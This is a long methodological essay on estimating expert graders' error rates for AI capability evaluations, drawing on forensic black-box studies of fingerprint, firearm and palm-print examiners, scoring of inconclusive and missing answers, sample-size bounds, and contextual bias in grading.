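To calculate the error rate, the evaluator checks the experts' judgments against an answer key and divides the number of errors by the number of judgments. Some experts will have declined to decide and some answers will be missing, so the evaluator has to choose how to count these cases. In forensic studies, different ways of treating them have changed the error rate more than tenfold. The remaining judgments aren't independent, because they come from a few people judging the same few cases.

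### Four ways to score an inconclusive answer

Take pairs of fingerprints from different fingers. Let *W* be the number of wrong identifications, *I* the number of inconclusive answers and *C* the number of correct exclusions. Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, compare four formulas for the false positive rate:

| Treatment of inconclusives | False positive rate |
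|---|---|
| Ignored | *W* / (*W* + *C*) |
| Correct | *W* / (*W* + *I* + *C*) |
| Half credit | (*W* + *I*/2) / (*W* + *I* + *C*) |
| Wrong | (*W* + *I*) / (*W* + *I* + *C*) |

The same formulas give the false negative rate for pairs from the same finger, with *W* now counting wrong exclusions and *C* correct identifications.

The fingerprint study that the FBI and Noblis ran in 2022 shows how much the choice matters. According to *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), 0.2 percent of responses to pairs from different fingers were wrong identifications, 69.8 percent were correct exclusions and 12.9 percent were inconclusive. In the other 17.2 percent, examiners judged the crime-scene print to be of "no value", meaning too poor to use. Researchers usually drop these responses, which leaves 82.9 percent of the total. If inconclusives count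 as wrong, the false positive rate is then (0.2 + 12.9) / 82.9, or about 16 percent. The other formulas give very different results:

| Treatment of inconclusives | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.3% | 6% |
| Correct | 0.2% | 5% |
| Half credit | 8% | 15% |
| Wrong | 16% | 26% |

Every row uses the same answers from the same examiners. The false positive rate varies most because wrong identifications are rare and inconclusives far outnumber them. Dropping the "no value" responses is also a scoring choice, and counting them as wrong would raise the false positive rate to about 30 percent.

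Luby and Kadane point out that US guidance on medical tests in effect uses the "correct" and "wrong" formulas as lower and upper limits on the error rate. Half credit gives a figure between the two, but the data give no reason to choose a half rather than, say, a tenth.

Ignoring inconclusives can produce absurd results. Some laboratories, including the FBI's, do not let examiners rule out a gun from its fine marks unless they have a gun of that make and model. In a study that supplies only bullets, examiners who follow this rule cannot give the right answer when the bullets don't match. They can only answer "inconclusive" or make a wrong identification. Luby and Kadane separately analyzed the participants in the FBI and Ames firearms study who never eliminated a gun in this way. These participants' false positive rate was 0.4 percent with inconclusives scored as correct and 100 percent with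 inconclusives ignored, because their only definite answers about non-matching bullets were mistakes.

Such rules vary from place to place. *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions*, which covers several black-box studies of firearms examiners, found stark differences in inconclusive rates between regions with different training and reporting norms. An evaluator comparing two groups of graders should therefore check that both had the same instructions about when to decline to answer.

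### Whether an inconclusive answer can be an error

Two bullets either came from the same gun or did not. An examiner who answers "inconclusive" has claimed neither, so the answer can't be false. For this reason Arkes and Koehler, two of the main participants in the dispute, would leave inconclusive answers out of error rates.

Dror and Scurich argue that an examiner who answers "inconclusive" can be misjudging the evidence. That answer is right when one of two prints is a smear, but an examiner who gives it when both are clear and detailed has failed at the task. In 2020 they recommended counting inconclusives as errors when they fail to meet some established criterion, according to *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*. One suggested criterion is a panel of experts' opinion on whether the evidence was good enough for a decision.

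Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, describe the problems with using a panel to judge examiners' answers. The panel could mark an examiner wrong for identifying the right gun because it believed nobody should have been able to identify it. Another panel, or the same one a year later, might disagree. The panel might also be confident but wrong about which gun was the source.

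These are good objections to the panel, but they don't justify leaving inconclusives out. *How to make better forensic decisions* explains that examiners who can answer "inconclusive" do so in the cases where error is most likely. An accuracy rate based on the remaining cases mostly describes the easy ones. Guyll and colleagues had 228 firearms examiners make 1,811 comparisons. Their definite answers were right more than 99 percent of the time, whether or not the cartridge cases came from the same gun. With inconclusives in the denominator, the examiners identified 93.4 percent of matching pairs but eliminated only 63.5 percent of non-matching ones.

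Reporting correct answers as well as errors avoids much of the dispute. Hicklin and colleagues defended their handwriting study on the grounds that it counted inconclusive responses neither as errors in the false positive rate nor as successes in the true negative rate, the share of non-matching pairs that examiners correctly exclude. In the 2022 fingerprint study, with "no value" responses dropped, the false positive rate was 0.2 percent and the true negative rate was 84 percent. Together, these rates show that examiners seldom made a false match but failed to resolve about one non-matching pair in six.

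### Dividing inconclusives between examiners and cases

Luby and Kadane propose a compromise that counts some inconclusives as failures by the examiners and attributes the rest to the cases. They use the pattern of answers to decide how many go in each group.

In their example, eight examiners each judge the same four items, and a quarter of all the answers are inconclusive. In one version, two examiners answer "inconclusive" to every item and the other six never do. Every item then has an inconclusive rate of 25 percent, while each examiner's rate is either 0 or 100 percent, so the two undecided examiners are evidently the reason for the inconclusive answers. In the other version, all eight examiners find the same item inconclusive and decide the other three. Every examiner then has a rate of 25 percent, while each item's rate is either 0 or 100 percent, so the difficult item is the reason.

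The method measures this with variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The share of inconclusives that it assigns to the examiners is

*r* = variance between examiners / (variance between examiners + variance between items)

In the version with two undecided examiners, the variance between examiners is 0.1875 and the variance between items is zero, so *r* is 1. In the version with one difficult item, the figures are reversed and *r* is 0. Luby and Kadane then calculate what they call a failure rate:

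failure rate = (wrong answers + *r* × inconclusive answers) / all answers

The estimate of *r* for non-matching pairs in the FBI's first fingerprint study was 0.20, after allowing for the fact that examiners saw different items. The failure rate was 4.2 percent and the false positive rate was 0.1 percent. For non-matching bullets, among examiners who sometimes eliminated a gun by its fine marks, *r* was 0.87, the failure rate was 50.7 percent and the false positive rate was 0.8 percent. Firearms examiners evidently disagreed far more than fingerprint examiners about when to decide, although the bullets may also have varied less in difficulty.

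The method has weaknesses for calculating a headline rate. If all the examiners are equally timid and avoid the same solvable cases, *r* is 0 and the method assigns no fault to any of them. A researcher can also lower *r* by adding some very easy and some hopeless items, which increases the variance between items without changing how anyone behaves. The estimates can also be unstable. For the firearms examiners who never eliminated a gun by its fine marks, the failure rate was 26 percent when Luby and Kadane used the observed inconclusive rates and 99.5 percent when they used a statistical model to adjust for who saw which items.

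Biedermann (2026), in *‘Inconclusives’: Divide and Conquer?*, welcomed the attention to patterns but objected to the concept, because an inconclusive is something an examiner reports, and an item can be difficult without being "inconclusive" itself. Biedermann also asked how a fifth of inconclusives can be errors in aggregate if nobody can say whether any particular one is an error. Luby and Kadane had tried to avoid this problem by calling the result a failure rate rather than an error rate, but Biedermann doubted that courts would know how to use the distinction.

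The variance calculation is more useful for deciding what to fix. If *r* is high, the evaluator should train the graders to a common standard for declining to answer. If it is low, the evaluator should look at the cases that nobody could decide, which may lack information. Experts who know they are taking a test may also choose "inconclusive" more often than they would at work, so the evaluator should check either finding against routine grading.

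### Undecided answers from graders

The undecided answers that graders and capability assessors give differ in meaning. "Partly correct" is a definite verdict, which fits a response that gives two of the three facts a question asks for. The answer key should therefore include this grade, and a grader who gives it to a fully correct response has made an error. If the evaluation awards half marks for partly correct responses, it is reasonable to count this as half an error, because the grader has removed half a mark.

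An answer of "unclear" is an abstention, like an examiner's "inconclusive", and is best scored according to how the evaluation treats it. In the example study of 20 biologists, the graders make 600 judgments of sound protocols. Suppose they correctly pass 480, wrongly fail 30 and mark 90 "unclear". The false positive rate, here the share of sound protocols in which graders find a fault, is 5 percent if "unclear" counts as correct and 5.9 percent if those answers are excluded. But if the real evaluation gives marks only to protocols that the grader passes, all 120 judgments without a pass make the model look weaker than it is, and the rate that matters for the result is 20 percent.

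An answer of "cannot rule out" usually leads to action, as it did with Claude Opus 4. If a developer responds to "cannot rule out" as it would to "dangerous", an evaluator should score the two answers the same way. An assessor who says "cannot rule out" about every model would then have a false negative rate of zero and a false positive rate of 100 percent, which is the right result for someone who cannot tell dangerous models from safe ones.

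Undecided answers can also be informative. In the study by Guyll and colleagues, examiners were six times as likely to answer "inconclusive" when the cartridge cases came from different guns as when they came from the same gun, so that answer was evidence that the guns were different. The researchers measured this with a likelihood ratio, which divides how often examiners give an answer when a claim is true by how often they give it when the claim is false. Suppose graders call 24 percent of faulty protocols "unclear" but only 6 percent of sound ones. The ratio is 4, so an "unclear" verdict multiplies the odds that a protocol is faulty by four. This would raise a 50 percent chance that the protocol is faulty to 80 percent.

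### Missing answers

Some experts never answer, and they may be avoiding the cases they would have got wrong. *Testing the Accuracy and Reliability of Palmar Friction Ridge Comparisons* (Eldridge, De Donno and Champod, 2021) was the first large study of palm prints. Its 226 participating examiners returned 12,279 decisions, including 12 false identifications (a false positive rate of 0.7 percent, ignoring inconclusives) and 552 false exclusions (a false negative rate of 9.5 percent).

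Many more answers were missing than these figures suggest. Khan and Carriquiry (2023), in *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies*, report that 328 people had enrolled. Nearly a third of them returned nothing. The 226 who responded were each assigned 22 non-matching pairs, 4,972 in all. Examiners recorded a comparison for only 2,560 of these pairs, and 775 of those comparisons were inconclusive. For the other 2,412 pairs, the examiner either gave no answer or judged the print to be of no value. Only 14 examiners compared all 22 of their pairs, and 41 compared none.

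If inconclusives count as correct, the 12 errors give a false positive rate of 0.5 percent, though the original study reported 0.4 percent. A standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 0.8 percent. This interval accounts for chance variation in the answers examiners gave, but not for missing answers. In principle, the rate for all 4,972 pairs could be anywhere from 0.24 percent, if every missing answer would have been right, to 49 percent, if every one would have been wrong.

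To narrow this range, Khan and Carriquiry had to make assumptions about the missing answers. In one model, examiners are equally likely to respond whether they would have been right or wrong. The estimated false positive rate is then 0.5 percent with inconclusives scored as correct and 0.6 percent with them treated as missing, both close to the published figure.

Their other model lets the chance of responding depend on whether the answer would have been wrong. It assumes that:

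- each examiner has a personal error rate, a chance of responding when they would be right, and a different chance of responding when they would be wrong
- each of these three quantities varies between examiners according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1
- once these quantities are fixed, an examiner's judgments are independent of one another
- nothing else matters, including how hard the prints are and how experienced the examiner is

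Under these assumptions, the false positive rate was 8.4 percent if inconclusives were scored as correct and 28.4 percent if they were treated as missing. Khan and Carriquiry therefore warn in their summary that error rates reported as low as 0.4 percent "could actually be at least 8.4%", or more than 28 percent.

The increase comes from the model's estimated link between missing responses and errors. All 12 false positives came from examiners who had compared most of their pairs. This pattern led to a best fit in which examiners avoid pairs they would get wrong, responding about 60 percent of the time when they would be right and 1 percent of the time when they would be wrong. A rate of 8.4 percent means about 418 errors in 4,972 pairs. Since only 12 were observed, the other 406 must be among the 2,412 missing comparisons, an error rate of 17 percent for those pairs. The 28.4 percent estimate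 similarly implies errors in 44 percent of the missing and inconclusive comparisons, slightly below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

That may be a fair guess at what would happen if examiners had to decide about prints they considered unusable, but it is a poor estimate of how often they make false matches in practice, when they can decline to decide. Khan and Carriquiry believe, but cannot prove, that more information about the prints and examiners would lower their estimates, so "at least" is too strong. Their more modest recommendation, to show courts the results of both models, is good because the published data don't show which is closer to the truth.

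An evaluator who employs the graders can do better than either model by going back for some of the missing answers. Suppose graders answer 1,080 of 1,200 cases and get 5 percent wrong. The evaluator picks 40 of the 120 unanswered cases at random, pays the graders to finish them, and finds eight errors, or 20 percent. The estimated error rate for all the cases is then

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%

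The software should also record why an answer is missing. A missing answer is less worrying if the grader ran out of time than if they opened a difficult protocol and closed it without answering.

### How many cases an evaluator needs

Suppose graders judge 300 sound protocols and pass them all. Their true error rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, and the judgments are independent, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent:

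*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

If experts make no errors in a set of judgments, the upper limit on their error rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of judgments. With an error rate above that limit, a perfect result would happen less than 5 percent of the time. An evaluator therefore needs about 60 judgments without an error to show that the rate is below 5 percent, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1 percent.

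The bound rises with each error, to 1.6 percent with one error in 300 judgments, 2.6 percent with three and 3.5 percent with five. An evaluator who expects some errors should therefore plan for more cases than an error-free result would require. The bound applies to only one kind of error, so a study that needs 300 sound protocols to measure false positives needs another 300 faulty ones to measure false negatives equally well.

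These calculations assume that judgments are independent, which is rarely true. Hendricks and Neumann (2019), in *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies in forensic science*, give three reasons: each person makes many judgments, many people judge the same case, and people with the same training tend to make the same mistakes. PCAST had described black-box judgments as independent, and Ulery and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals as if they were, although they knew they were not. Hendricks and Neumann reanalysed the first fingerprint study by simulating it many times and keeping the error rates that reproduced the real results. Their estimates were similar, but their intervals were much wider.

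For repeated judgments by the same person, there is a simple correction. If each grader judges *m* cases and *ρ* is the correlation between errors by the same grader, then

effective number of judgments = actual number / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

A correlation of 0 means that one error by a grader says nothing about the chance of another, while a correlation of 1 means that each grader is either always right or always wrong. Suppose 15 graders judge 20 cases each and the correlation is 0.05. The effective number is 300 / 1.95, or about 154, and the upper bound after a perfect result is about 2 percent instead of 1 percent. The same 300 judgments are worth more if more people make them:

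| Graders | Cases each | Effective number | Upper bound with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 60 | 5 | 250 | 1.2% |
| 15 | 20 | 154 | 1.9% |
| 5 | 60 | 76 | 3.9% |

If the graders make no errors in a study, the evaluator cannot estimate the correlation from it and has to take a value from an earlier study or try several plausible ones. With a correlation of 0.2, the effective number for 15 graders with 20 cases each would be only 63, and the upper bound on the error rate would be nearly 5 percent.

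This correction applies when an evaluator treats the graders as a sample from a larger group, such as all virologists. If the 15 graders are the developer's whole team and the evaluator wants to know how often that team errs, the sample already includes everyone. The 1 percent bound then applies to the team's average error rate, provided that the cases are varied enough.

Often they are not. In the specimen study, 20 graders make 600 judgments of 60 faults, ten judgments for each fault. Suppose, as before, that they miss 15 percent, with ten faults missed by eight of their ten graders, ten missed by one, and 40 missed by nobody. If all 600 judgments were independent, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points either way. But the evaluator really has only 60 faults to generalise from. Their individual miss rates are 80, 10 or 0 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.295, so the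 margin of error is

1.96 × 0.295 / √60 ≈ 7.5 percentage points

The true miss rate for faults of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 7.5 to 22.5 percent. Hiring 20 more graders to judge the same 60 protocols would hardly narrow that range, while writing 60 more faulty protocols would narrow it considerably. The small number of guns limited the firearms study in the same way.

### Estimating graders and cases together

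In the specimen study, graders see different mixtures of cases, so a grader's raw score depends partly on luck in the assignment. Educational testers deal with this problem whenever students sit different versions of an exam. Luby, Mazumder and Junker (2019), in *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior*, applied one of the testers' standard tools, the Rasch model, to the FBI's first fingerprint study. The model gives each examiner a proficiency, *θ*, and each item a difficulty, *b*, and assumes that

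probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *b*))

When proficiency equals difficulty, the examiner has a 50% chance of being right. A computer finds the proficiencies and difficulties that together best fit all the answers.

Suppose two graders both get 95 percent of their cases right, one on cases of difficulty 0 and the other on cases of difficulty 2. Under the model, their proficiencies are about 2.9 and 4.9. On cases of difficulty 2, the first grader would be right only 72 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the second. Luby and colleagues found that real examiners who had scored between 94 and 96 percent varied substantially in estimated proficiency, because some had seen harder pairs than others.

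The model works only if the graders' cases overlap. It also needs a rule for handling inconclusive answers. Luby and colleagues treated them as missing for reasons unrelated to the answer, which favors examiners who avoid difficult pairs. A single proficiency estimate can also hide which type of error a grader tends to make. One fingerprint examiner who had made a false identification still received a fairly high estimate because they missed few matches. An evaluator who cares more about one type of error should fit the model separately to sound and faulty cases, as Luby and Kadane did with matching and non-matching pairs.

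Models of this kind also temper extreme scores. A grader who makes no mistakes in 30 cases is probably not perfect, and one who makes six is probably better than a 20 percent error rate suggests. A simplified version, which ignores differences in difficulty, pulls each grader towards the average of the pool:

estimated error rate = (errors + *k* × pool average) / (cases + *k*)

The number *k* is the weight given to the pool's average, measured in cases, and it depends on how much graders differ. If the within-grader correlation is 0.05, *k* is (1 − 0.05) / 0.05, or 19. With a pool average of 5 percent, the estimate for the grader with six errors falls from 20 to 14 percent, and the estimate for the grader with none rises from 0 to 1.9 percent. Hendricks and Neumann value this feature because it can flag people likely to err before they have a recorded mistake.

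### When one person makes most of the errors

The one careless participant in the 2022 fingerprint study more than doubled its pooled false positive rate. To and Cuellar count 11,394 responses to non-matching pairs. According to *Episode 282* (2025), a podcast discussion of the study, 23 of them were false identifications, and that participant made 13. If that person judged all 80 of their assigned non-matching pairs, their false positive rate was 16 percent, and everyone else's combined rate was about 0.09 percent.

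The usual margin of error does not reflect this. If all 11,394 responses were independent, the 95 percent interval would run from 0.13 to 0.30 percent. But if one examiner in 156 is this careless, a new random sample of 156 people would include no such examiner 37 percent of the time. The measured error rate would then probably be around 0.09 percent, which is below the interval.

The effect is greater in a small team. A group of 15 graders drawn from the same population would have a 9 percent chance of including someone this careless. That person would raise the group's error rate from about 0.09 percent to about 1.2 percent.

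An evaluator can check without a statistical model whether the error rate depends heavily on a single grader or case, by recalculating the rate without each grader in turn and then without each case. If leaving out one grader halves the rate, the report should give both figures.

The developer should not simply remove that person's answers and publish the lower rate. If the person still grades real evaluations, the higher rate applies. If the developer has reassigned them, it should test the remaining graders on new cases, because dropping the worst scorer lowers any team's measured error rate, even when the worst score was bad luck.

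## Testing and limiting the effect of irrelevant information

The error rates calculated so far describe graders who see little besides the case they are grading. In a real evaluation, a grader may also know which model wrote an answer, what result the developer hopes for and what a colleague thought of the answer. Contextual bias is a shift in judgment caused by information that is irrelevant to the question, and it can make a grader's real error rate higher than the measured one. Forensic scientists have studied it for about twenty years and still disagree about how much it matters.

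### The forensic experiments

In 2006, the psychologist Itiel Dror and his colleague David Charlton gave fingerprint examiners prints that the examiners had judged before. This time, they also told the examiners either that the suspect had confessed, which implied a match, or that the suspect had a verified alibi, which implied no match. The examiners changed 17 percent of their earlier judgments, according to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025).

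The stories may not explain all of those changes. When the FBI retested examiners without any story, the examiners failed to repeat about 10 percent of their identifications and exclusions. If Dror and Charlton's examiners were equally inconsistent, the stories would account for only about 7 of the 17 percentage points. This estimate is rough because the studies used different prints and examiners, but it shows why a bias experiment needs a control group. Dror (2016) likewise distinguishes an expert's reliability on identical data from the expert's "biasability".

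In a smaller but more famous experiment, Dror, Charlton and Peron (2006) gave five examiners pairs of prints that each had matched in real casework, and told them these were the prints from the Mayfield error. Four of the five changed their decision. The experiment had no comparison group that saw the prints again without being told this.

Researchers in a later experiment solved this problem by randomly shuffling the ranked lists of similar prints that a database search returns, so that chance determined which print came top. As Stewart and Kukucka describe, examiners spent longer on the top print and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

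Cooper and Meterko's *Cognitive bias research in forensic science*, published in 2019, reviewed 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines. Both reviewers worked at the Innocence Project, which tries to free wrongly convicted people. They concluded that examiners are susceptible to several kinds of bias. Eleven of the studies concerned fingerprints and each of the other disciplines had only one to three, so the evidence for most disciplines is thin. Nine studies tested the effect of information about the suspect or the crime, and four tested the effect of knowing an earlier examiner's conclusion.

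Curley, Munro and colleagues argue in *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions* that this research is too weak to support firm recommendations. They repeat several of Cooper and Meterko's own criticisms: many samples were small, some researchers used statistical tests that did not suit their data, and nobody had described how they randomised participants. Curley and colleagues add that the five-examiner study had no control group.

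However, they also cite evidence that irrelevant information did not affect examiners' assessments of shoe prints, and that it had no effect in one of two studies of bullets. In another experiment, fingerprint experts made 4 errors and novices made 46, and the context influenced the novices more than the experts.

The most direct challenge is a more recent study, *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material* (Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues, 2024), which gave fingerprint examiners and students varying amounts of case information before they compared fingerprints and shoe prints. Withholding the information, or removing only the irrelevant parts, made no difference. The examiners did better than the students on fingerprints but no better on shoe prints, so results from students may be a poor guide to experts working in their own field.

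These findings are compatible if context matters mainly when the evidence is unclear. Stewart and Kukucka cite studies in which case information affected judgments of difficult fingerprints more than easy ones, and of distorted bite marks more than pristine ones. A grader will probably fail a protocol that heats bacteria to 82°C, whatever they have been told about its author, but may be easier to sway over an incubation time that is slightly short.

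### How a shifted threshold changes both error rates

Irrelevant information can change an expert's conclusions without making the expert worse at seeing differences. William Thompson, a criminologist, models this in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*. The model scores each pair of fingerprints by how similar they look to the examiner. Prints from the same finger usually score higher than prints from different fingers, but the two ranges overlap. The examiner declares an identification above one threshold, an exclusion below a lower one, and "inconclusive" in between.

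Thompson fitted the model to the FBI's first fingerprint study. The scale is set so that scores for different fingers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for the same finger have a mean of 3.52 and a standard deviation of 1.54. The examiners' threshold was 2.97 for identification and 1.21 for exclusion.

Suppose that news of a confession makes an examiner readier to see a match, so both thresholds fall. These parameters then give the following rates:

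| Fall in both thresholds | False identifications | False exclusions | Correct identifications | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15% | 6.7% | 64% | 430 |
| 0.25 | 0.33% | 4.8% | 70% | 210 |
| 0.5 | 0.68% | 3.4% | 75% | 110 |
| 1 | 2.4% | 1.6% | 84% | 35 |

The likelihood ratio here is the rate of correct identifications divided by the rate of false ones. It drops quickly, so an identification becomes much weaker evidence. (Thompson's own figures are slightly higher, starting at about 500.) A fall of one standard deviation cuts false exclusions to about a quarter but multiplies false identifications by 16.

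Averaging the false positive and false negative rates can hide this. With equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, a fall of 0.5 reduces the combined rate of false answers from 3.4 to 2.0 percent, so the examiner appears to have improved even though false identifications have more than quadrupled. An evaluator testing for bias should therefore compare false positives and false negatives separately.

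Thompson modeled the effects of a shift, but he assumed the shift rather than measuring it. Some experiments fit the pattern. Curley and colleagues describe one in which people declared more matches when the crime was serious, although their overall accuracy did not change.

### Experts and the side that hires them

An expert's employer can also be a source of irrelevant information. Courts had long suspected that expert witnesses favour whoever hires them, but lawyers also choose experts who already lean their way. To separate these two explanations, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how likely sex offenders were to reoffend. They assigned each expert to a side, leading some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

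The experts all scored the same four offenders. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, they received two days of training and $400. Each also met a supposed lawyer for their side, who made mildly slanted remarks and hinted at more paid work. A defence lawyer might say, for example, that not every sex offender poses a high risk.

Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference for any offender was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average prosecution expert would have scored that offender higher than about 80 percent of the defence experts did. The Association's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* notes that some experts showed no bias.

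Palo Alto University's *What should forensic psychologists know about PCL-R training* explains that the effect was stronger on scores from the PCL-R, which relies on clinical inference about personality, than on those from the more structured Static-99R. This suggests that a rubric of specific, checkable items would limit the effect in an AI evaluation better than asking experts for an overall impression of danger.

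Nobody has repeated this experiment with people who evaluate AI models, but they work under similar conditions. Developers pay many of them, brief them and may hire them again. The direction of any bias is harder to predict than in court, because a developer may hope for low danger scores so it can release a model, while a biosecurity contractor may have built its reputation on warning about risks.

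Refusing payment might not remove an evaluator's bias toward the developer. Murrie and colleagues did not vary the fee, so their experiment does not show whether money, the lawyer's remarks or belonging to a side caused the bias. An unpaid evaluator who wants early access to the next model also has a reason to please its developer.

A better solution is for an outside body to hire the graders and not tell them whose model they are grading. When that is impossible, the developer can commit to giving its graders a fixed amount of future work before it sees any scores. It can also have graders hired by someone else mark some of the same answers. A difference between the two groups' scores would show how much the result depends on who hired the graders, but it would not prove that allegiance was the cause, since the employers may have recruited different kinds of people.

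### Expectations about a model and suggestions from one

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's reputation affects how people rate it. They had 162 people each use one of six models to produce an image, a job application message and some humorous acronyms. Each person first saw a page supposedly describing their model, but for two-thirds of them it described a stronger or weaker model from the same family.

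Before they started, people who expected a stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who expected a weaker one. Using the model narrowed this gap but did not close it. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people had actually used, and the description had no significant effect. Whether the model had met people's expectations and how confident they felt working with it predicted how their opinions changed, but the quality of the work did not.

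The participants were ordinary users rating their experience. GPT-5 scored the quality of their work and agreed only modestly with human raters. An expert marking a protocol against a rubric has a firmer basis for a score than these users had. The finding applies more directly to red-teamers, who rate a model's helpfulness after hours of talking to it, often knowing that it is the developer's newest and strongest. Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding the model's identity or measuring people's expectations whenever an evaluation relies on users' judgment.

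Suggestions from an AI model can have a larger effect. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label themes in excerpts from community conversations, producing more than 7,000 annotations. Some saw labels suggested by an AI model and others worked unaided. In the main dataset, a majority of unaided annotators chose only 40 percent of GPT-4's suggested labels. A majority of those who saw the suggestions chose 81 to 87 percent, depending on how the software displayed them.

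Showing annotators GPT-4's suggestions made the model look much better when it was graded against their labels. Schroeder and colleagues used the majority's labels as an answer key and graded GPT-4 with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong and missed labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the key from unaided annotators and 0.79 against the key from annotators who had seen its suggestions. Agreement among the annotators also rose. All five chose a suggested label 8 percent of the time when unaided and 38 percent of the time when the software had highlighted it. An evaluator who treats high agreement as a sign of quality would therefore prefer the labels influenced by the suggestions.

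The themes were partly a matter of opinion, so nobody can say which labels were right. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a task with known answers, asking 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. People caught 82 percent of the garbled numbers, but only 31 percent of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. People who liked AI overlooked more errors than sceptics did. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, and neither did making the first three suggestions all correct or all wrong.

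In the same study, half the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right, so the extra work raised their threshold for rejecting. Graders who must describe a fault when they fail a protocol, but can pass one with a single click, have the same incentive to avoid rejecting. A grading form should therefore require similar effort for both verdicts, for example by asking graders who pass a protocol to name its riskiest step and explain why it would work.

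### What a grader needs to know

Thompson gives a test for deciding which information is relevant. Suppose that two fingerprints came from the same finger. Would the information change how similar you expect them to look? Then suppose that they came from different fingers, and ask again. If the answer is no both times, the information is irrelevant. In symbols, with *E* for what the examiner sees, *H* for either explanation and *C* for the extra information, *C* is irrelevant if

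*p*(*E* | *H*, *C*) = *p*(*E* | *H*)

under both explanations. A curved surface can distort a print, so knowing about the surface is relevant. A confession is irrelevant because it changes nothing about the ridges. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* similarly lists the item, the surface and the method of developing the print as things an examiner should know, and the suspect's criminal record or alibi as things the examiner should not. Yet examiners learn of the suspect's criminal history in more than 40 percent of cases, according to Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*.

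A person grading a laboratory protocol needs the task, the rubric and a list of the equipment available, because a step that requires a missing machine will fail. The following five items do not help decide whether a step works:

| Information | How it could affect the grade | Who should learn it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| The model's name | The grader expects brilliance or blunders | The capability assessor, with the results |
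| The experimental arm | The grader favours the result they expect | The statistician, once all grades are final |
| The danger threshold | The grader nudges a score over or under the line | The capability assessor, from the start |
| A colleague's score | The grader defers to it | Both graders, after each has recorded a verdict |
| The automated grader's score | The grader adopts it | The grader, after recording a verdict, if at all |

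The model's name is the hardest case, because a grader who knows that the model writes fluently even when it is wrong might rightly give less weight to polished prose. The evaluator can give every grader that warning without naming the model.

Hiding a name also fails if the writing reveals it. After grading, the evaluator should ask graders to guess which arm each answer came from. If the two arms are equally common and the blinding worked, about half the guesses should be right. If 70 percent are right, the graders were not really blind.

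Hiding irrelevant information from graders works much better than asking them to disregard it. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Made-up verdicts from face-recognition software influenced their answers even though the researchers had told them to ignore the software.

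### A worked test

An evaluator can measure whether any of these items affects its own graders by adding random assignment to a black-box study. In the specimen study, 20 biologists make 600 judgments of sound protocols and 600 of faulty ones. Suppose the organisation running it wants to know how seeing an automated grader's verdict affects the biologists' judgments.

For each grader, the organisation shuffles the sound protocols and divides them into three equal groups. The first group carries no verdict, the second carries the line "automated grader: pass" and the third "automated grader: fail". It then does the same with the faulty protocols. A grader with 30 of each kind therefore sees ten sound and ten faulty protocols under each condition, in random order. Because the verdicts are unrelated to the protocols' quality, any consistent difference in grading between the groups comes from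 the verdicts.

Graders should agree beforehand to a study in which some information may be false, and the organisation should tell them afterwards which verdicts it invented. It should never plant false verdicts in an evaluation that a developer will use.

If graders have to choose between pass and fail, the results might look like this:

| Verdict shown | Sound protocols wrongly failed | Faulty protocols wrongly passed |
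|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 200 (5%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| "Pass" | 6 of 200 (3%) | 52 of 200 (26%) |
| "Fail" | 24 of 200 (12%) | 18 of 200 (9%) |

Seeing "pass" instead of "fail" raises the share of missed faults from 9 to 26 percent. If the judgments were independent, the margin of error on that 17-point difference would be about 7 points either way. They are not fully independent, so a safer check is to reshuffle the verdict labels several thousand times, separately for each grader's sound protocols and faulty protocols. If almost none of the reshuffles produces a difference as large as 17 points, chance is a poor explanation.

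The organisation can also check whether the verdicts moved the graders' threshold or made them worse at telling good protocols from bad. It converts each percentage into *z*, the number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, and calculates

separation = *z*(share of faulty protocols failed) − *z*(share of sound protocols failed)

The result is 2.7 with no verdict and 2.5 with either verdict. The graders could tell the two kinds of protocol apart almost as well with a verdict as without one, so the verdicts mostly moved their threshold.

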